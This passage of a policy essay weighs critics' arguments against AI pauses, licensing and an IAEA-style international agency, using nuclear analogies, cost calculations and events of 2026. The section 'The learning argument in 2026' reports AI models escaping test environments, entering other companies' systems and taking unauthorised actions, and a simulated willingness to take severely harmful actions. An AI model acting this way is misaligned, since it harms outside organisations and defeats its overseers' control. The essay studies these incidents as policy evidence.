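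Accidents also explain much of the nuclear industry's decline, according to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. After the Fukushima accident, support for nuclear energy fell around the world, Japan halted its plans for new reactors, and Germany closed all 17 of its plants. On this account, the benefits of nuclear power were lost because the industry failed to prevent a disaster, and an AI developer who wanted to keep the public's permission would do well to avoid one. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, defend the nuclear rules. They object that governments are loosening long-established radiation standards to power data centres, with no tested alternatives to replace those standards.

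Both readings can be true, since regulators may have been too strict about some reactors and accidents may have made them stricter. Neither helps much in deciding how cautious to be about AI, because nobody has seen how bad an AI accident can be.

### The case against licensing

At Altman's Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator suggested the nuclear commission as a model for the licensing agency Altman wanted, and Altman agreed that it was "a great analogy". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher turned critic, preferred the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Bailey replied the same day in Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to a patient. He also claimed, without giving figures, that slow approvals cause more deaths than quick approvals of drugs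 that regulators later withdraw.

Bailey sided with the hearing's third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, who noted that companies already have a legal duty to take reasonable care. A lender is liable for discrimination whether a person or an algorithm denies the loan.

The critics also objected that licences protect the companies that already have them. The Center for Growth and Opportunity called a licensing rule a "government-created moat" that would exclude open-source developers. Broughel compared it to occupational licensing, which raises prices by keeping newcomers out of a trade, and suggested registration or certification as lighter alternatives. Mangu-Ward pointed out that the leading AI companies had a head start, billions invested and good reason to want to help write the rules. Altman dismissed such worries as dishonest, but Marcus, who supported licensing, warned of the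 same danger at the hearing.

The risk of capture is real, but it depends on where the licensing threshold lies. Altman proposed licensing only efforts above a certain scale of capability. He told the senators that very few companies could afford to train such models, which he thought would make the agency's job easier. A startup far below the threshold would need no licence. Licensing would protect incumbents from competition if the threshold stayed fixed while ordinary systems grew past it, or if Congress let the incumbents set it.

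The two objections are also in tension. By Bailey's own account, strict licensing on the nuclear model did not benefit the established reactor companies. Rules light enough for the big AI companies to welcome would probably not come close to destroying their industry. A licensing system could cause some of each harm, but it could hardly cause both in full.

By 2026 the United States had a voluntary process in which the government reviews the most advanced models before release. In August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that officials were applying it unpredictably and by opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Developers did not have permissionless innovation, even without a licensing law. But the critics' preference for existing agencies had spread. The trade publication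 Forkast reported that in September the G20 governments endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators for AI.

### Cato's position and the rules the critics accept

Huddleston was Cato's main voice on this subject. In July 2023 she told PYMNTS that she was wary of calls to regulate AI "writ large", because the label covers everything from chatbots to the return of an online purchase. She argued that regulation should address specific, clear-cut harms, which differ between fields such as farming and education, and that existing law already covers many of them. She also expected several agencies to rush to claim authority, and wanted Congress to decide formally which had it.

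Huddleston (2024), in *White House Overreach on AI*, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that President Biden's executive order was both an overreach and a turn toward precaution. She objected in particular to its use of the Defense Production Act, a law for national security emergencies, to make developers of high-risk systems notify the government and submit to adversarial testing. She argued that even people who liked the policy should worry about a president taking powers that Congress had not granted. This constitutional argument does not depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

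Cato applied the same standard to the other party when Trump's allies put forward the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in 2026. Cato's writers called it "a kitchen sink of internet and AI regulation", as quoted in AlterNet's *'Make users numb'*.

All of these writers accepted that some laws should apply to AI. Hanson accepted rules to stop AI from giving medical advice without enough expertise or helping students cheat, and suggested insurance for people who lose their jobs to it. Broughel thought it reasonable to restrict software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

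Bailey went furthest, endorsing in the May debate a United Nations report that called for moratoriums on technology such as real-time facial recognition until governments could ensure that its use "cannot violate human rights". That burden of proof is at least as heavy as the one he rejected in the pause letter. He could answer that limits on the state differ from limits on private inventors, and many libertarians would agree. But his objection to the letter would then rest on who bears the burden as well as on the limits of human foresight.

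### When the first error cannot be undone

Trial and error works if someone survives the error and can correct it. Supporters of a pause think this might not hold for advanced AI, because people could not try again if a system permanently escaped their control. Cochrane replied, in the passage chandsooran quotes, that with looms, cars, planes and nuclear power "there has always been time to learn". That is a fair summary of the past, but the two sides disagree about whether there will be time to learn with AI.

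Broughel took this problem more seriously than most of the critics. He conceded that society may get only one chance at a policy for an existential risk, and that strict oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. He still made resilience the default, by which he meant relying on markets and wealth to cope with dangers as they appear. In the eight scenarios he set out for advanced AI, he found resilience the better choice in four and prevention clearly better in none. This count is weak evidence, however, because the scenarios are not equally likely or equally grave.

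Broughel also warned against "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which any sacrifice seems justified to avoid even a remote chance of the end of humanity. To guard against it, he demanded empirical proof that the problem exists and that the solution would work. Asking for proof that the solution would work is reasonable, but demanding proof of the problem could, taken literally, mean waiting for the disaster, though Broughel presumed there would be early signs.

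A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a delay forgoes $0.5 trillion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion. The delay pays for itself if

(reduction in the probability of catastrophe) × $1,000 trillion > $0.5 trillion.

The reduction therefore has to exceed 0.0005, which is 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000.

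The cost figure is close to one that Huddleston used. She cited an estimate that AI could raise global output by $7 trillion over a decade. If that is the total gain, spread evenly, six months of it comes to $0.35 trillion. If it is instead the yearly gain reached after a steady ten-year rise, delaying that rise by six months would cost about $3.4 trillion within the decade, and the threshold would rise to 0.34 percentage points. Both calculations assume that a pause would stop every gain from AI, which the 2023 proposal would not have done.

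To justify a pause, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent needs it to remove only one two-hundredth of the danger, while someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent needs it to remove half. A low estimate of the risk therefore makes a pause harder to justify but does not rule it out.

Even with the same dollar figures, the conclusion can reverse if a pause makes catastrophe more likely. Broughel thought it might, because careful companies would stop while rogue states, terrorists and criminal hackers carried on. Many critics said the same of China. If a delay raised the probability by 0.05 percentage points, it would add an expected loss of $0.5 trillion to the $0.5 trillion in forgone benefits, and a costlier catastrophe would make the delay look worse.

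Most of the real dispute is about whether a pause would work. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of a debate about pausing AI, lists this question first among the main disagreements. Bailey's brief remark that a moratorium would do little for safety therefore matters more than his list of failed prophecies, but he barely argued for it. Supporters had to explain what researchers would learn in six months that they could not learn while training continued, and the pause letter contained little about that beyond shared protocols and outside audits.

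### The learning argument in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies reported the kind of errors the critics expected people to learn from. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then found that their own models had entered outside systems during security tests.

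On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of the three companies and asked them to pause AI development. He quoted their promises to do so and argued that it was time to keep them. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models became too capable for its safety procedures, and OpenAI and Meta had made similar commitments in 2025 about "critical" levels of danger.

Londoño answered for Cato three days later. He thought it unfair to hold back the Anthropic and Meta models, since testers had left an internet connection open by mistake. In the OpenAI case, the model had followed its instructions in ways its testers had not foreseen, but Londoño saw even this mainly as a lesson in building better test environments. He argued that a pause would let attackers catch up with the people defending computer systems. He also disputed Sanders's alarm about AI-designed viruses, because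 the ones in question kill drug-resistant bacteria and might lead to new treatments.

Londoño relied on what Anthropic had said at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, treated the events as closer to operational failures. In September the company revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that its models had behaved in a misaligned way, explaining away strong evidence that they were on the real internet and recklessly pursuing their tasks when this could do harm. By then the company had found a fourth incident. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks, and it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four.

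Human error was therefore necessary but does not fully explain what happened. Londoño's explanation fits a separate case even less well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that one of the company's models also took unauthorised actions in a test for which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

The aftermath gives the learning argument some support. Nobody reported irreversible harm, and the company added tests for the behaviour it had missed. In a simulated version of the worst case, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic was cautious about applying that result to the real world.

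But the learning was slow and partly accidental. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe, one incident from January went unnoticed until August, and the company at first misread its own evidence. Two of Hanson's reasons for leaving AI alone also look weaker. The harm fell on organisations that were neither the seller nor its customers, and it happened during the laboratory testing that he expected to keep software safe.

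Anthropic now supports a coordinated and verifiable slowing of the most advanced AI development so that safety research can keep up, a conclusion Londoño had rejected. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this publicly in September, and some lawmakers replied that pacing was not enough, as Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported. A critic of licensing might note that a leading company stands to gain when everyone slows down.

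Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a much stronger bill. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill combines the open-ended pause and the approval agency that the critics had opposed separately in 2023.

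Londoño's point about attackers is the most serious objection to such a bill, because it implies that a pause would increase the danger. A pause would leave defenders with the models they already have, so they would fall behind only if attackers kept improving. That could easily happen if the pause applied only to American companies. Sanders and Casar hope to prevent this through international agreements.

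## Arguments against an international AI agency: the experience of arms control

A pause or licensing law in one country does not stop developers in another. In spring 2023 two groups proposed an international agency to close that gap, and both cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check that countries with nuclear power are not secretly making weapons. The critics replied that arms control has a poor record and that AI would be harder to control than uranium.

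### Two proposals for an agency

The first proposal came in April from Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford. Their Economist article, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, named dangers that ranged from cybercrime and misinformation to new toxins. They wanted a "global, neutral, non-profit" body, a phrase Marcus later quoted in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*. Governments, large technology companies, universities and others would support the body, which would look for both technical and political solutions. *The world's very big AI test* (Wright, 2023) reports that they offered the IAEA as one model and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, as a softer one. Marcus recalled being amazed when Altman endorsed the idea at the Senate hearing in May.

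Six days after that hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a stricter version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then put it into law. Developers working below the threshold would not need a licence or face audits.

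The three men also proposed limiting the agency to existential risk and leaving other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. They did not want it to stop superintelligence altogether, which they thought would take something like global surveillance and might fail even then.

### Thierer's case against global control

The fullest response was Thierer's (2023) *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute. He finished it before OpenAI's post appeared, so it discusses the agency Marcus and Reuel proposed but not OpenAI's.

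Thierer argued that no major power would give up a capability while its rivals were pursuing it. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, had refused to join the 1997 treaty banning land mines. Russia had said it would not comply with a ban on autonomous weapons, and the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel also opposed one. Over 60 countries, among them the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military AI in February 2023, but the call was vague enough for each country to interpret as it liked. Governments were also spending heavily on computing. Britain, for example, had recently set aside £900 million for AI research computing and a supercomputer.

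Most of this evidence concerns weapons. A country that gives up mines while its neighbour keeps them is worse off. If the supporters of international control are right, however, an uncontrollable superintelligence would also endanger the country that built it. Leaders who believed this would have a reason to sign an AI treaty that they do not have for signing a mine ban. Few leaders believed it in 2023, so Thierer's prediction was reasonable, but it depends on their opinions staying the same.

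Thierer then gave examples of countries breaking or leaving arms control treaties. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and immediately began a huge secret weapons programme. South Africa and Iraq also broke the convention, and North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Early in 2023, the IAEA reported that 2.5 tons of uranium had gone missing in Libya. Thierer wrote that if physical materials were this hard to control, it was difficult to see how anyone would control algorithms.

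The Soviet case is a poor guide to the IAEA model because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and, as Thierer noted, no real means of enforcement. The Libyan case is also ambiguous, since inspectors noticed the loss. Thierer granted that arms control had achieved something. The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 by the time he wrote. He could not tell how much of the decline was due to treaties and how much to the enormous cost of making a bomb, and he thought cost would not hold back AI in the same way.

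### Surveillance and soft law

Thierer took his example of a full control regime from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has argued that some future invention might be too destructive to manage by trial and error. Bostrom listed five ways to contain such a technology.

- Stop dangerous information from spreading.
- Restrict access to the necessary materials, instruments and infrastructure.
- Deter wrongdoers by making it likelier that they get caught.
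- Be more cautious and do more work on assessing risks.
- Set up surveillance and enforcement that can interrupt a destructive act.

Thierer rejected surveillance of research. He doubted that any world body could persuade every government to let it monitor all scientific work in real time, or that it could cover every place where risky research might happen. He expected that scientists doing useful work would fear for their trade secrets and that rogue states would carry on regardless. He also thought surveillance on this scale would itself be a disaster, a point he repeated at the Brookings panel.

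He saw more merit in restricting materials, deterring wrongdoers and assessing risks, at least for autonomous weapons. He also accepted narrow export controls, citing the Biden administration's limits on selling advanced chips to China, but he expected buyers to get around such limits once other sellers appeared. His acceptance of these controls is hard to reconcile with his claim that computing power is too easy to obtain for anyone to control.

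Instead of a regulator, Thierer recommended constant dialogue and soft law, meaning standards, codes and informal agreements that are not legally binding. His examples included the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow and the engineering groups that keep the internet running by "rough consensus". He argued that small groups of states could move faster than the United Nations, and suggested the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) and Digital Nations, a group of ten countries that share expertise on digital government.

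He even allowed for an AI body modelled on the IAEA, which might audit algorithms and award seals of approval, as long as its standards were voluntary. Marcus and Reuel had asked for a non-profit agency that would bring companies and governments together to find solutions, so he was closer to them than his attack on global regulators suggests. He mainly objected to an agency that could force a developer to stop.

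### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

Thierer cited Yudkowsky's essay to show how extreme the proposals had become. He did not name Yudkowsky in the text, referring to him as a "prominent AI ethicist". He wrote that the essay suggested governments consider airstrikes on data centres, "potentially even with nuclear weapons".

The nuclear part is wrong. In the original TIME article of 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. In a note dated 31 March, he explained that he meant the risk that the other country would retaliate, and that he still opposed using nuclear weapons first. Thierer's study came out more than two months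 after that note.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* made the same mistake, saying that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten uncooperative countries with nuclear weapons. His wording invited some confusion, because his essay ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

Thierer's main worry remains after the error is corrected, because bombing a nuclear power's data centre could start a war, as Yudkowsky openly said. Both men thought that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would fail. Thierer concluded that bans are futile, while Yudkowsky concluded that members would have to enforce a ban against outsiders, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. Thierer feared that covert attacks would replace treaties, citing Stuxnet, the computer virus, probably American and Israeli, that sabotaged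 Iran's uranium enrichment.

### Free speech and the IAEA's record

The Reason Foundation objected to Marcus and Reuel's proposed agency on other grounds. Marcus and Reuel had suggested that the agency develop tools against misinformation and consider how governments might penalise people who spread it widely. The foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warned that any ruler who wanted to silence critics could then cite the agency's experts as an outside authority. It also asked who would speak for "society at large" in an organisation where governments and big technology companies already had most of the power.

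This is a fair objection to the misinformation clause. It is much weaker against OpenAI's proposal, which left speech outside the agency's remit, though an agency's remit can grow over time.

The commentary also rejected the comparison with nuclear power, but its reasoning helps the case for an international agency. It described the IAEA's goals as limited and measurable, and credited its inspections with making violations hard to hide. It argued that AI is different because millions of people use it for purposes nobody can list in advance, and they cannot all sign an agreement. But users would not need to sign, because governments would, and under OpenAI's plan inspectors would visit only the few developers above the threshold.

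*AI's Future*, an essay in the classical-liberal online magazine Law & Liberty, is more critical of the IAEA. Most of the essay opposes domestic licensing, but one passage cites Cowen's observation that the agency has had difficulty preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The essay argues that an AI agency would do worse because countries' risky AI research is harder to detect than their nuclear research. It also advises waiting to regulate existential threats until they are closer and regulators understand them better.

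### How well inspectors have caught cheating

Baker (2023) examined the record in more detail in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which Thierer cites in a footnote without mentioning its findings. The paper covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American agreements with the Soviet Union and later Russia to limit weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. In each category, the strongest inspection system in wide use had no known major failure.

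The IAEA's older, weaker agreements mainly covered facilities that a country had declared, and inspectors missed secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Outsiders discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had nearly built a bomb while working in buildings next to the ones under inspection. Dozens of governments then accepted additional protocols that let inspectors investigate suspected sites elsewhere in their countries. Cowen's observation therefore describes the older agreements well but the newer ones less well. No country has acquired a nuclear weapon while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since North Korea left the treaty before acquiring one.

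The good record is based on few cases. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapon under an additional protocol, and although inspectors detected undeclared work there, they could not establish the details. Inspectors also rely on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. An AI agency would probably need the same help, which would have to come from governments that are competing with one another.

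For AI, Baker reached "qualified optimism" about one method, which would require two other things to be in place first. Chips used for very large training runs would have built-in mechanisms, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity, and inspectors would check that these were present and intact.

- Researchers would need to develop secure and affordable ways of checking chips without exposing company or state secrets.
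- Governments would need to set up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later.

The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, which is a reason not to follow Law & Liberty's advice to wait. But Baker dealt only with verification. He did not try to show that governments would want a treaty, and he thought they were less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons.

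### Can anyone count the chips?

Thierer based his claim that AI research needs only consumer hardware on a 2016 article. The claim is true of much research, but training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips made by a handful of companies. Hendrycks had made a similar point to him at the Brookings panel.

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, have based a draft treaty on this fact. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses.

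| Size of training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the operations it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. Members of the treaty would also track new chips from the factory, search for existing ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site.

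A rough calculation shows why home computers are not yet a loophole. If a high-end graphics card can sustain 10¹⁴ operations per second, it would have to run for 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years, to reach 10²⁴ operations, even if memory were no obstacle.

But that protection does not last. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, six years of progress would cut it by a factor of 729, so the same card would need about five months. The four researchers acknowledge that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong and might be impossible. So Thierer was mistaken about frontier training in 2023, but he may eventually be right if research continues.

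The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. It would ban work that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

Thierer's warning about surveillance applies much more strongly here than to OpenAI's agency, because a ban on ideas requires governments to track the people who might have them, whereas inspectors can visit a data centre without watching the public. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers and propose narrow mandates, transparency and control by several countries. They also argue that the present course is worse for liberty, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence,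 though this will persuade only readers who think someone is likely to build one.

The researchers largely agree with the critics about China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore want the two countries to lead the treaty together and bring others in with incentives and sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, they want the two to consider stronger measures to disrupt the work. They admit that neither government is worried enough to agree to this, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

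### The great powers in late 2026

By late 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was calling for international rules. On 16 September, he warned that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Critics had said much the same about the pause letter, but Guterres used the point to argue for more coordination.

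He became more specific at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted countries to develop a framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that a first step could be to agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted them to build on two existing UN bodies, a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue.

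Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

Unlike Guterres's framework and the compact, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security already exists (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, The Next Web, 2026). Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

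The great powers have so far not bound themselves, as Thierer predicted. In September, President Trump had top technology executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) noted. But nobody has yet offered Washington and Beijing a binding treaty, so the prediction that they would refuse to sign one has not been tested.

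The Paris Call is also a problem for Thierer's alternative. He recommended voluntary agreements among small groups of states and companies because joining them requires little. The Paris Call is that kind of agreement, but the two countries with the most advanced AI did not join.
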